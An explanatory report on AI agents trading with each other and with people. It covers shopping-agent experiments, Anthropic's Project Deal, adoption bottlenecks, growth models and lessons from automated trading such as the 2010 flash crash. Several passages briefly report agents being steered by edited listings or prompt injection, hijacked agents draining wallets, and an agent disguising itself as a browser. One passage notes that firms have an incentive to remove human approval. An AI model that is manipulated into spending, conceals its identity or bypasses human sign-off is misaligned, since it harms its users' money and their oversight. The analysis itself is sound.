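Honest-looking changes to a product listing can also affect what agents buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a mock online store. The agents favoured products in the top row and those endorsed by the store, and were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. Small edits to a product's description could substantially increase its sales.

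All of these tests date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Those models probably resist crude tricks better, as Sonnet 4.5 already did. But they may not compare offers more carefully, because Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that took the first proposal every time in some tests. Microsoft has published the marketplace's code, so a company could run its own agent through these tests before giving it a budget.

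### What happens when one agent is better than the other

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the office messaging system without going back to them for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

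Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one whose results counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was around 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

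The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

People may pay closer attention to a car than to a box of ping-pong balls. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and the weaker model's deals were never carried out. Still, people would have the same trouble noticing the difference in bigger purchases, because a person who sees only their own agent's deal can't know what a better agent would have got.

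Tougher instructions didn't close the gap. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who did the same paid no less than other buyers. Careful instructions are therefore a poor substitute for a good model, and a firm should compare its agent's deals with those of another agent given the same task.

### Why agents might buy more from outside

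The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms do some things themselves partly because using a market has costs, such as those of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do much of this work very cheaply, which would change what firms make and what they buy.

Suppose a small exporter spends $1,000 a month having its staff check customs forms. An outside specialist charges $700, but finding the specialist, agreeing terms and monitoring the work costs another $400. The firm keeps the job in-house because outsourcing would cost $1,100. If an agent cuts the $400 to $100, the total falls to $800 and the firm hires the specialist.

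Shahidi and colleagues add that some tasks nobody would have bothered with will become worth doing. An agent can ask 50 plumbers for a quote as easily as one. But if every customer does this, plumbers will have far more requests to answer, and the paper lists such congestion among the likely side effects.

But agents can also make in-house work cheaper. If the exporter's staff use an agent to check the forms for $600 a month, the firm has no reason to buy from outside. In software this is already an alternative, since a coding agent can write a small tool that the firm would otherwise subscribe to.

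The saving also depends on the cost of monitoring. The agent can find a specialist for almost nothing, but somebody still has to check that the customs forms are correct. If the $100 leaves out the cost of checking, the firm may pay for it later in fines. Agents' habit of taking the first offer weakens the argument further, because cheap search does little for a buyer whose agent doesn't compare offers.

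Agents should do best where the customer's wishes are simple. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with buying one, where the school, the commute and the age of the roof all matter. By that measure, exchange-rate data is easier for an agent to buy than a snowboard. If easier buying speeds up deployment, it will therefore probably do so first in standard services that a program can describe and test.

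### Can a shop refuse an agent?

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon objected that the agent presented itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as that user.

Both have a point. It seems odd that a customer who can lawfully buy a kettle can't use software to buy it for her. But Amazon has to protect customers' accounts, and it can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief's program if neither identifies itself. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out, because it sells advertising to people who browse, and an agent may ignore the ads. Shahidi and colleagues expect decisions about whether to admit rival agents to affect how much competition there is. One of the paper's five authors works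 for Amazon, though the paper does not represent the company's views.

Shops can also turn agents away by accident. Forter warns that agents using a shop's ordinary pages look like the automated traffic that security rules are meant to stop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Web Bot Auth standard let an agent sign its requests so that the shop can identify it. The shop can still refuse to serve an agent it has identified.

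### Who pays for a bad purchase?

It isn't clear who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase or prompt injection diverts its money. Visa names four candidates: the user who delegated the task, the platform running the agent, the model's developer and the merchant. It says existing laws were not written for this kind of delegation and that clear precedents may not exist yet. As a card network, Visa has a stake in how people settle these disputes.

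A signed mandate would help in some cases. If the mandate allows running shoes for up to $100 and the agent spends $300, the customer can prove that the agent exceeded the limit. But if the agent buys an uncomfortable pair for $90, the mandate shows only that the customer authorised a purchase like this one, as it would have for the snowboard.

Small payments between programs are harder to dispute than card payments. Card refunds rely on one identifiable order and a customer who notices the problem, but an agent may make thousands of payments an hour to other agents, which then make payments of their own. Visa reports that there is no settled way to reverse such a chain. It can also be hard to find out who owns an agent, because registration is voluntary and most owners don't register their agents, according to Hodge.

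Hodge adds that these payments are usually too small to trigger banks' checks on large sums, and too numerous for checks designed around human customers. At the rate of Bitquery's busiest wallet, a hijacked agent could make a million one-cent payments in about four days, costing its owner $10,000 unless the wallet held less.

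## How much faster can deployment go when agents are the customers?

An agent can buy exchange-rate data through x402 in seconds, but an organisation still has to evaluate, integrate and approve a new service before using it. How much time agents save depends on which of these steps they take over.

### A 20-day adoption cycle

A hypothetical firm takes 20 days to start using a new AI service. Computers do 2 days of work, such as copying data and running tests. People spend 6 days on evaluation, 8 on integration and 4 on approval. The firm then hands some of the human steps to agents that work 100 times faster.

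| Step | People do it (days) | Agents evaluate and integrate (days) | Agents also approve (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integration | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Approval | 4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Total | 20 | 6.14 | 2.18 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 3.3 | 9.2 |

The same calculation works for any process whose steps follow one another. Call the total time T, the share of it that agents speed up p, and the factor by which they speed it up s. The faster part now takes pT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

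speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 work on computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of processors. The slow part is people's thinking about unfamiliar problems, which adding agents doesn't shorten.

However fast agents become, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the cycle they speed up. Evaluation and integration make up 70% of the cycle, so agents that did both instantly would make it only 3.33 times faster. Agents that were ten times faster than people and also handled approval would make it 5.3 times faster. A firm in a hurry therefore gains more by giving up human approval than by buying better agents, which gives it a strong commercial reason to remove the last point at which a person can refuse.

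Gains can be much smaller when AI speeds up only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives an example in which AI writes designs 20 times faster, but writing originally took only a fifth of the total time, so the whole process becomes 1.235 times faster. This calculation can mislead, according to the paper, because real projects don't run strictly in sequence.

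For example, the firm might seek approval while its staff are integrating the service, as some NHS trusts did. The original cycle would then take 16 days, because the 4 days of approval would fit inside the 8 days of integration. With fast agents, the cycle would take 6.06 days, a speed-up of 2.6 instead of 3.3. If the approval committee meets once a month, finishing the tests a week early may save no time.

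A firm might also use faster agents to do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point using Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl's law. In the six days that people needed to evaluate one product, the agents could evaluate 100. The cycle would still take 20 days, but the firm might choose a much better product.

### When approval becomes a queue

The table assumes that approval always takes four days, but it could take longer if agents send the approvers more requests. Imagine a committee that can decide one request a day on average and receives 0.75 a day. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

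time = 1 / (decisions per day − requests per day) = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 days

If faster evaluation raises the number of requests to 0.95 a day, the average becomes 20 days. The full adoption cycle then takes just over 22 days, longer than it did before the firm had agents. If more than one request arrives each day, the backlog keeps growing.

*Queue & AI* (2026) describes this problem in software development, where AI drafts code quickly and people then have to review more of it. Each task takes less human time on average, but a few take much longer because reviewers miss errors that create extra work later. These tasks also delay everyone waiting behind them.

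Firms can speed up approvals without letting agents approve their own requests. According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), companies that use AI governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production as companies that don't. For evaluation tools, the figure is nearly six times. Databricks sells such tools, and a company with many projects has more reason to buy them, so the tools may explain little of the difference. Still, software that records test results in a standard form should help a committee decide faster.

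The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, a person has to check the AI's work after each of its steps, and the firm is better off using no AI. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, one check covers both and AI becomes worthwhile. A firm could therefore let agents evaluate and integrate a product in one run and have a person check the work at the end. But an error in the evaluation would then affect the whole integration before anyone saw it.

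### Weak links in the whole economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) similarly models how scarce tasks limit a whole economy. It treats output as the result of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. The "elasticity of substitution", written σ (sigma), measures how easily they can. When σ is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, cap output however much the economy produces of the rest.

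When σ is one half, the model leads to the same formula as the adoption cycle. Divide all tasks into those that AI speeds up, with output Y₁, and all others, with output Y₂. Total output Y follows

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. The share of total costs that goes to the first group is a₁Y/Y₁, which we can call p. If AI multiplies Y₁ by s and nothing else changes, total output grows by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). With unlimited productivity in those tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − p). Perfect automation of tasks that make up half of all costs would therefore only double output.

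For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that unlimited productivity multiplies output by 1/(1 − p) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). They apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they roughly estimate at a third of GDP.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 | Gain in output, σ = 0.75 |
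|---|---|---|---|
| Software (p = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (p = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, but the result for cognitive work depends heavily on that choice. The elasticity may also rise over time as people find ways around a shortage. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture transcript, the economist Anton Korinek gives the example of an energy shortage, which leads people to develop technologies that use less energy.

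History suggests that weak links are real. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed at around 2% a year over the same period.

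As machines improve, the remaining human tasks take up a larger share of the total. In the adoption cycle, approval goes from 20% of the time to 65% once agents do the evaluation and integration. Aghion and colleagues link this pattern to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving activities to take up a growing share of spending. In one of their simulations, machines eventually do almost every task, but people earn about two thirds of GDP from the few that are left.

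Jones and Tonetti's history of American business also suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving automation where it already exists. They estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if existing machines had kept improving. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks were automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

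In simulations of the future, growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. Explosive growth requires the last weak links to disappear. If people must always do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

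These dates depend on how soon AI can do new tasks, which critics dispute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Some economists' models also produce faster growth without removing every bottleneck. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can become explosive provided that automation reaches new tasks fast enough.

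Weak links don't slow harmful uses of AI the way they slow beneficial ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damage to a single link can do a lot of harm, so someone who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't need AI to be good at anything else. Some of the risks of AI may therefore arrive early, while the benefits may be delayed until people adapt.

### Agents that build what other agents adopt

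Agents can create new services as well as buy existing ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that agents were creating most new databases on Neon by late 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. An agent that orders a database while building an app is both a customer and a supplier. If other agents then adopt the app, supply and demand for services grow together.

Hadfield and Koh give two reasons why deployment could reinforce itself. Agents of the same type may work better together, so each sale would make the next one more attractive. Agents also produce data as they work, which developers can use to improve them. A firm with many agents could then get better ones, win more work and collect more data.

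Whether growth continues depends on r, the number of further services that each new service leads agents to build. If r is 0.9 and each round of building takes one adoption cycle, 100 new services lead to 90 more, then 81, and so on, for a total of 1,000. A shorter cycle reaches that total sooner but doesn't change it.

If r is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last, and the length of the cycle makes an enormous difference.

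| Adoption cycle | Rounds in a year | Growth in new services per round after a year, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 18 | 6-fold |
| 6.14 days | 59 | 290-fold |
| 2.18 days | 167 | 8.5 million-fold |

The last figure is impossible, since computers, money or useful things to build would run out long before then. But the comparison explains why people disagree so much about speed. Faster adoption only makes a limited amount of deployment happen sooner when r is below 1, but if r is above 1, a cycle nine times shorter can change the outcome completely, at least until growth hits some other limit.

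Nobody has measured r. To estimate it, a researcher would have to track services that agents build and count how many attract other people's agents. The Neon figures can't provide this count, because agents abandon many of their databases. ASPERN's records of about $1 million in payments between agents suggest that paid trade of this kind is still tiny, although agents may also use each other's services for free.

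Agents might also prefer to do the work themselves. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that trade with each other using a fixed amount of money. In its two-agent version, neither agent buys from the other unless buying at least doubles the benefit it gets from each dollar.

An example with two agents shows why a lower gain isn't enough. One agent gets a benefit of 1 from each dollar it spends on its own production and 1.8 from each dollar it spends on the other's services. If both agents always buy from each other, each ends up with half the money, so the first agent's benefit is half of 1.8, or 0.9. If the first agent makes everything itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1.

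The factor of two comes from the assumption that an agent keeps its money when it makes something itself. A real agent would have to pay for electricity and computing either way, so it might buy even when the gain is much smaller. The model is more useful as a reminder that customers who also have to think about future income won't always buy a better service.

### Compute, energy, physical trials and law

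If agents did every human step in the 20-day cycle instantly, the 2 days of machine work would remain. Faster computers could shorten that work if the firm can get them, but supply has changed quickly. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that in June 2026, shortages of memory and chip packaging were restricting businesses' access to AI chips and affecting cloud prices.

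By the end of November some of the pressure had eased. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they needed. The newsletter post *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on one type of chip by almost 30%. It adds that restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips could free up more capacity in the United States.

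Spare servers suggest that chips were no longer the tightest limit for these companies. Their customers may have adopted AI more slowly than they expected, which would fit the human adoption bottleneck. But the companies could also have made their models more efficient or misjudged a competitor. A surplus can disappear within months if agents start making many more requests, since an agent can use far more computing than the person who started it.

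New capacity takes longer to build. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that data centres are taking so long that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled equipment for existing buildings. Such equipment avoids part of the delay, but every site still needs power. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that a country with a weak electricity grid will have less capacity to run agents, no matter how readily its firms adopt them.

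Korinek suggests estimating the fastest possible growth from how long robots and server farms would take to build another set of themselves. If that took five years, the machine economy could grow by about 15% a year, and if it took two, by 41%. Software agents can copy themselves in seconds, but they depend on factories, power lines and mines that take longer to build.

Korinek also estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. With a σ of one half, unlimited productivity in that part would raise output by 11% to 25%, compared with 50% under Jones and Tonetti's estimate of a third. He expects the remaining physical work to attract heavy investment because automating it would be so valuable.

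Better software can't shorten some physical processes. A medical trial might need 6 months of work for design, approval and analysis, and 12 months to see how patients fare. If agents did the 6 months of work 100 times faster, the trial would still take just over 12 months, making it about 1.5 times as fast overall. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as a blood test result, instead of waiting for the final outcome, but first they have to show that the sign reliably predicts that outcome.

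Law can also set a minimum time. Public bodies in many countries must wait between choosing a supplier and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object. An agent that writes the contract in a minute still has to wait. Unlike the course of a disease, a legal waiting period can be changed by lawmakers, and firms that lose money while they wait have a reason to lobby for shorter ones. Unclear liability for agents' purchases may also slow adoption, even where the purchases are legal.

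### Do agents need human customers in the end?

An old objection to an economy of machines is that somebody has to buy what it produces. An agent's purchases are derived demand, so the money for them usually comes from a person or from a firm that sells to people. If human budgets don't grow, it seems agents can't keep buying more.

Human budgets limit trade between agents less tightly than this suggests. Say a family pays an agent $100 to plan a trip. The agent keeps $40 and spends $60 on services from other agents, which also pass on 60% of what they receive. Payments total $250, all funded by the family's $100. If each agent kept only $10 of every $100, payments would total $1,000. The family would have spent no more, and national income would be the same because it counts only the value added at each step.

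Agents are also far from using up existing human budgets. PitchBook estimates that they handle about 1% of the work AI could affect, which implies that they could grow many times over by taking on tasks people already pay for. A shortage of final customers is therefore unlikely to slow deployment in the next few years, but it could later if automation takes away the wages that people spend.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas explains the worry with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines take over the fishing and then the coconut harvest, so the workers have no wages and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so they have no reason to build more.

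His model makes this more precise. People buy some basic amount whatever their income, written κ (kappa), and then spend a fraction m of each extra dollar they earn. If firms produce only what people buy, output is

Y = κ / (1 − m)

In Imas's example, workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners spend 20%. When workers receive 60% of income, the share of each extra dollar spent across the economy, m, is 0.62. With basic consumption, κ, at 38, output is 100. Imas then supposes that advanced AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, which lowers m to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise κ only to 40, because people already have enough of most things. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Basic consumption would have to double to keep output at 100.

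This version of the model leaves out investment, where the owners' unspent money would normally go. When Imas adds it, investment would have to rise from 15% to more than 50% of output to prevent a fall. He considers that unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities, and in his example output drops to 37.

Even so, Imas expects weak demand to slow growth and thinks a fall in output is unlikely. For output to fall, workers' share of income would have to collapse, owners would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing about it. But owners could develop new wants, just as people in 1900 didn't know they would want air conditioning or video games, and governments could use a public investment fund to give everyone a share of the income from machines.

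Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need human buyers. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike, as things that use up resources to maintain themselves and supply labour in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. One possible outcome of his model is a working economy in which machines produce only for other machines. In his later lecture, he says he doesn't think people should want this.

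Machine owners could expand through ordinary investment, without selling anything to households. If machines worth $100 million produce $30 million of equipment and power in a year, and $10 million of that replaces worn-out machines, the owners can use the other $20 million to expand. If they reinvest at this rate every year, their stock grows by 20% a year, or about sixfold in a decade. They might do this because they expect to consume more later, or because they want market share or power. Korinek points to large technology companies, which spend heavily on their own growth while their shareholders have little control.

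Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when such growth reaches what they call "automation breakaway", the point where savings from the income of machines and AI cover all the investment that further automation needs. Before then, automation depends on workers' savings and can undermine itself by cutting wages too soon.

For example, suppose an economy with an income of 100 needs 24 of investment. Owners of machines and AI receive 50 and save 40% of it, or 20. Workers receive 50 and save 10%, or 5, so 4 of the investment must still come from workers. If automation raises the owners' share of income to 65%, their savings rise to 26, which covers all the investment. Their savings would still cover it if total income fell to 96, because 40% of their 62 is about 25. Edhan and Hellman similarly prove that a shift in income towards machines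 can help automation finance itself even when it lowers total output.

Edhan and Hellman disagree with Imas about what happens to money that owners don't spend. In Edhan and Hellman's model it finances more automation, while in Imas's much of it finances nothing, because firms won't build capacity when they expect few customers and interest rates can fall only so far. Korinek shows that machine-to-machine growth is possible, but owners still have to choose it. They could keep choosing it for decades if each generation of machines makes the next one cheaper, so weak consumer demand won't reliably slow deployment.

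Rapid growth also wouldn't prove that people were getting what they want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, which gives households a lot of influence over what firms produce. If AI replaces their labour and their share of income falls, firms may turn towards the needs of AI operations instead. Prices might not correct this. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. In that model, the market misallocates resources if buyers can't identify the machines that copy themselves too readily.

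Reinvestment among machines is easy to confuse with circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The developer now has the chips and may use them to build a profitable product, but until it does, the sales are poor evidence of demand for AI.

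Reinvestment and circular deals can overlap, so the useful test is what the spending leaves behind. Reinvestment leaves machines that produce enough to maintain and expand the stock, while a circular deal may leave idle chips and investors who still expect a return. A circular deal also brings in no savings from outside the companies involved, which matters because investors have begun to ask whether enough capital exists for everyone's AI spending plans, as Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*. If lenders stop believing that outside customers will eventually pay, deployment could slow sharply even as agents keep improving.

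## What happened when machines became the main traders in financial markets?

Financial markets have the longest history of programs trading with each other. Most of these programs aren't AI agents, since they follow fixed rules or statistical models written for one purpose. But they took over trading in which people used to agree to every deal, and exchanges kept detailed records of what happened next.

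### How much trading machines do

The best public figures cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) sorted trades on CME Group's American exchanges by whether a person or an automated system entered each order. Both authors worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets.

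| Type of futures | Automated share of volume, November 2014 to October 2016 | Automated share of volume, November 2016 to October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Automation spread fastest in markets where people had done most of the trading, but in futures on the Nasdaq 100 share index, the automated share fell from 77.1% to 74.0%. The term "automated" covers both a firm that trades thousands of times a day and a pension fund whose manager decides to sell and lets software split up the order.

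The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on an index of large American companies. In the later period, machines were on both sides of 55.3% of E-mini volume and on one side of another 35.1%, while people traded with people in 8.9%. Machines were on both sides of 80.0% of trading in Japanese yen futures and 29.0% in corn futures.

These shares are close to what chance would produce. If machines enter 73% of orders and orders meet at random, machines will be on both sides of about 53% of trades (0.73 × 0.73). Trade between machines therefore starts out tiny but grows quickly, roughly doubling from 25% to 49% of the total as machines' share of orders rises from 50% to 70%. By the same arithmetic, if agents are a tenth of buyers and a tenth of sellers in a market, only 1% of deals are between agents.

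People still chose the strategies, set limits on how much a program could buy or lose, and could switch it off. Machines did 77% of ordinary E-mini trading but only 32% of spread trading, such as swapping a contract that is about to expire for a later one. But people could no longer look at each trade. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* observes that traditional safeguards had relied on human judgment and human speeds.

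### Cheaper trading and the race for speed

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated the job of sending out its best prices, which clerks had done by hand. It switched a few stocks at a time, so Terrence Hendershott and two colleagues could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't. The faster updates attracted more algorithmic trading, and large companies' stocks had narrower spreads, the gap between the best buying and selling prices that investors pay when they trade. Small companies' stocks showed no clear gain. The researchers warned that they had studied a mostly calm, rising market and couldn't tell how the programs would behave in a falling one.

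Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied 26 high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds or less, on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. On average, these firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, so prices reflected news sooner. But they were only a few seconds ahead of everyone else, which makes little difference to someone who holds a share for ten years.

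The CFTC (2019) looked for harm in 30 futures contracts between 2013 and 2018. Automated orders became more common in all the commodity markets it studied, but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not rise along with them. This is reassuring about ordinary days, but end-of-day prices can't show a crash that reverses within an hour.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that much of the spending on speed is wasteful. Suppose ten equally fast firms are watching a share, and one of them is offering to sell it at $10.00. News arrives that makes the share worth $10.05. The seller rushes to cancel its offer while the other nine rush to accept it. Because the exchange handles messages one at a time, the seller wins only one race in ten, and it has to charge ordinary investors a wider spread to cover the money it loses when it doesn't win.

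Any of the ten firms would pay for a slightly faster cable, since even a tiny lead lets it take the whole profit. If they all buy one, each firm has the same chance as before but has spent the money. Budish and his co-authors compared the E-mini with a fund that tracks the same index. The typical price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

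Budish and his coauthors proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them all at once, so that firms compete on price. Making a shopping agent wait for every seller's offer before choosing would be a similar remedy. Budish and two other researchers later studied data from the London Stock Exchange, where races to trade first made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. An exchange could achieve that saving without bringing back human traders.

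### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In May 2010 the E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The table is based on the joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
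| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders that had bought early in the fall sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price drops about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and an automatic rule stops trading |
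| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The fund's program had a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was 900. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500, although no new buyers had arrived. The program used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, and for a few minutes this greatly overstated the real amount.

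The regulators' report also describes an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund company. Traders then combined manual orders with software that took account of price and time, and they needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program finished in about 20 minutes. The sale went around 15 times faster because people no longer set its pace, and the market couldn't absorb the orders at that speed.

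In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied fast traders using a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They used the label "High Frequency Traders" for the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day but never held much. Over the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts, out of more than 15,000, did 34% of all trading.

They could not hold nearly enough to absorb the sale. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, while in the minutes before the crash investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more than other investors wanted to buy. A market that looked deep because so much was changing hands had little room for anyone who needed to sell and stay out. (Heavy traffic between AI agents could mislead in the same way, if most of it is the same money or work going round.)

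The fast traders didn't malfunction either. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the days before. The slower market makers did change their behaviour. Testing each fast trader's software alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the trouble came from how the programs reacted to one another.

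Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several people in the market dispute the regulators' account and don't think the fund's sale caused the crash. The timing weakens their case, because the program sold nearly half its order in 13 minutes while buyers were disappearing. But the market was already unusually volatile that afternoon, and the same program might have done little damage on a calmer day. American authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that they said had added to the pressure.

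### What the five-second pause did

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule called a circuit breaker paused trading in the E-mini, with no decision by anyone at the exchange. CME had programmed it to apply when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could execute. An auction then set a new starting price.

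CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The company was defending its own safeguard, but FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the CFTC's staff also found that spreads quickly returned to normal afterwards. One crash isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have come back anyway. Still, the price had been falling for minutes and started rising almost as soon as trading resumed.

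The five-second pause was long enough for programs to collect new prices and for a trader who was already watching to enter an order, but too short for a person to investigate anything. If the pause worked, it did so by breaking the chain of reactions.

It also covered only futures. Individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some traded at a penny because programs accepted "stub quotes", which dealers had posted at prices so far from the market that they never expected anyone to accept them. Exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices.

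### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's activation flag, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed.

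When the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. The firm ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others.

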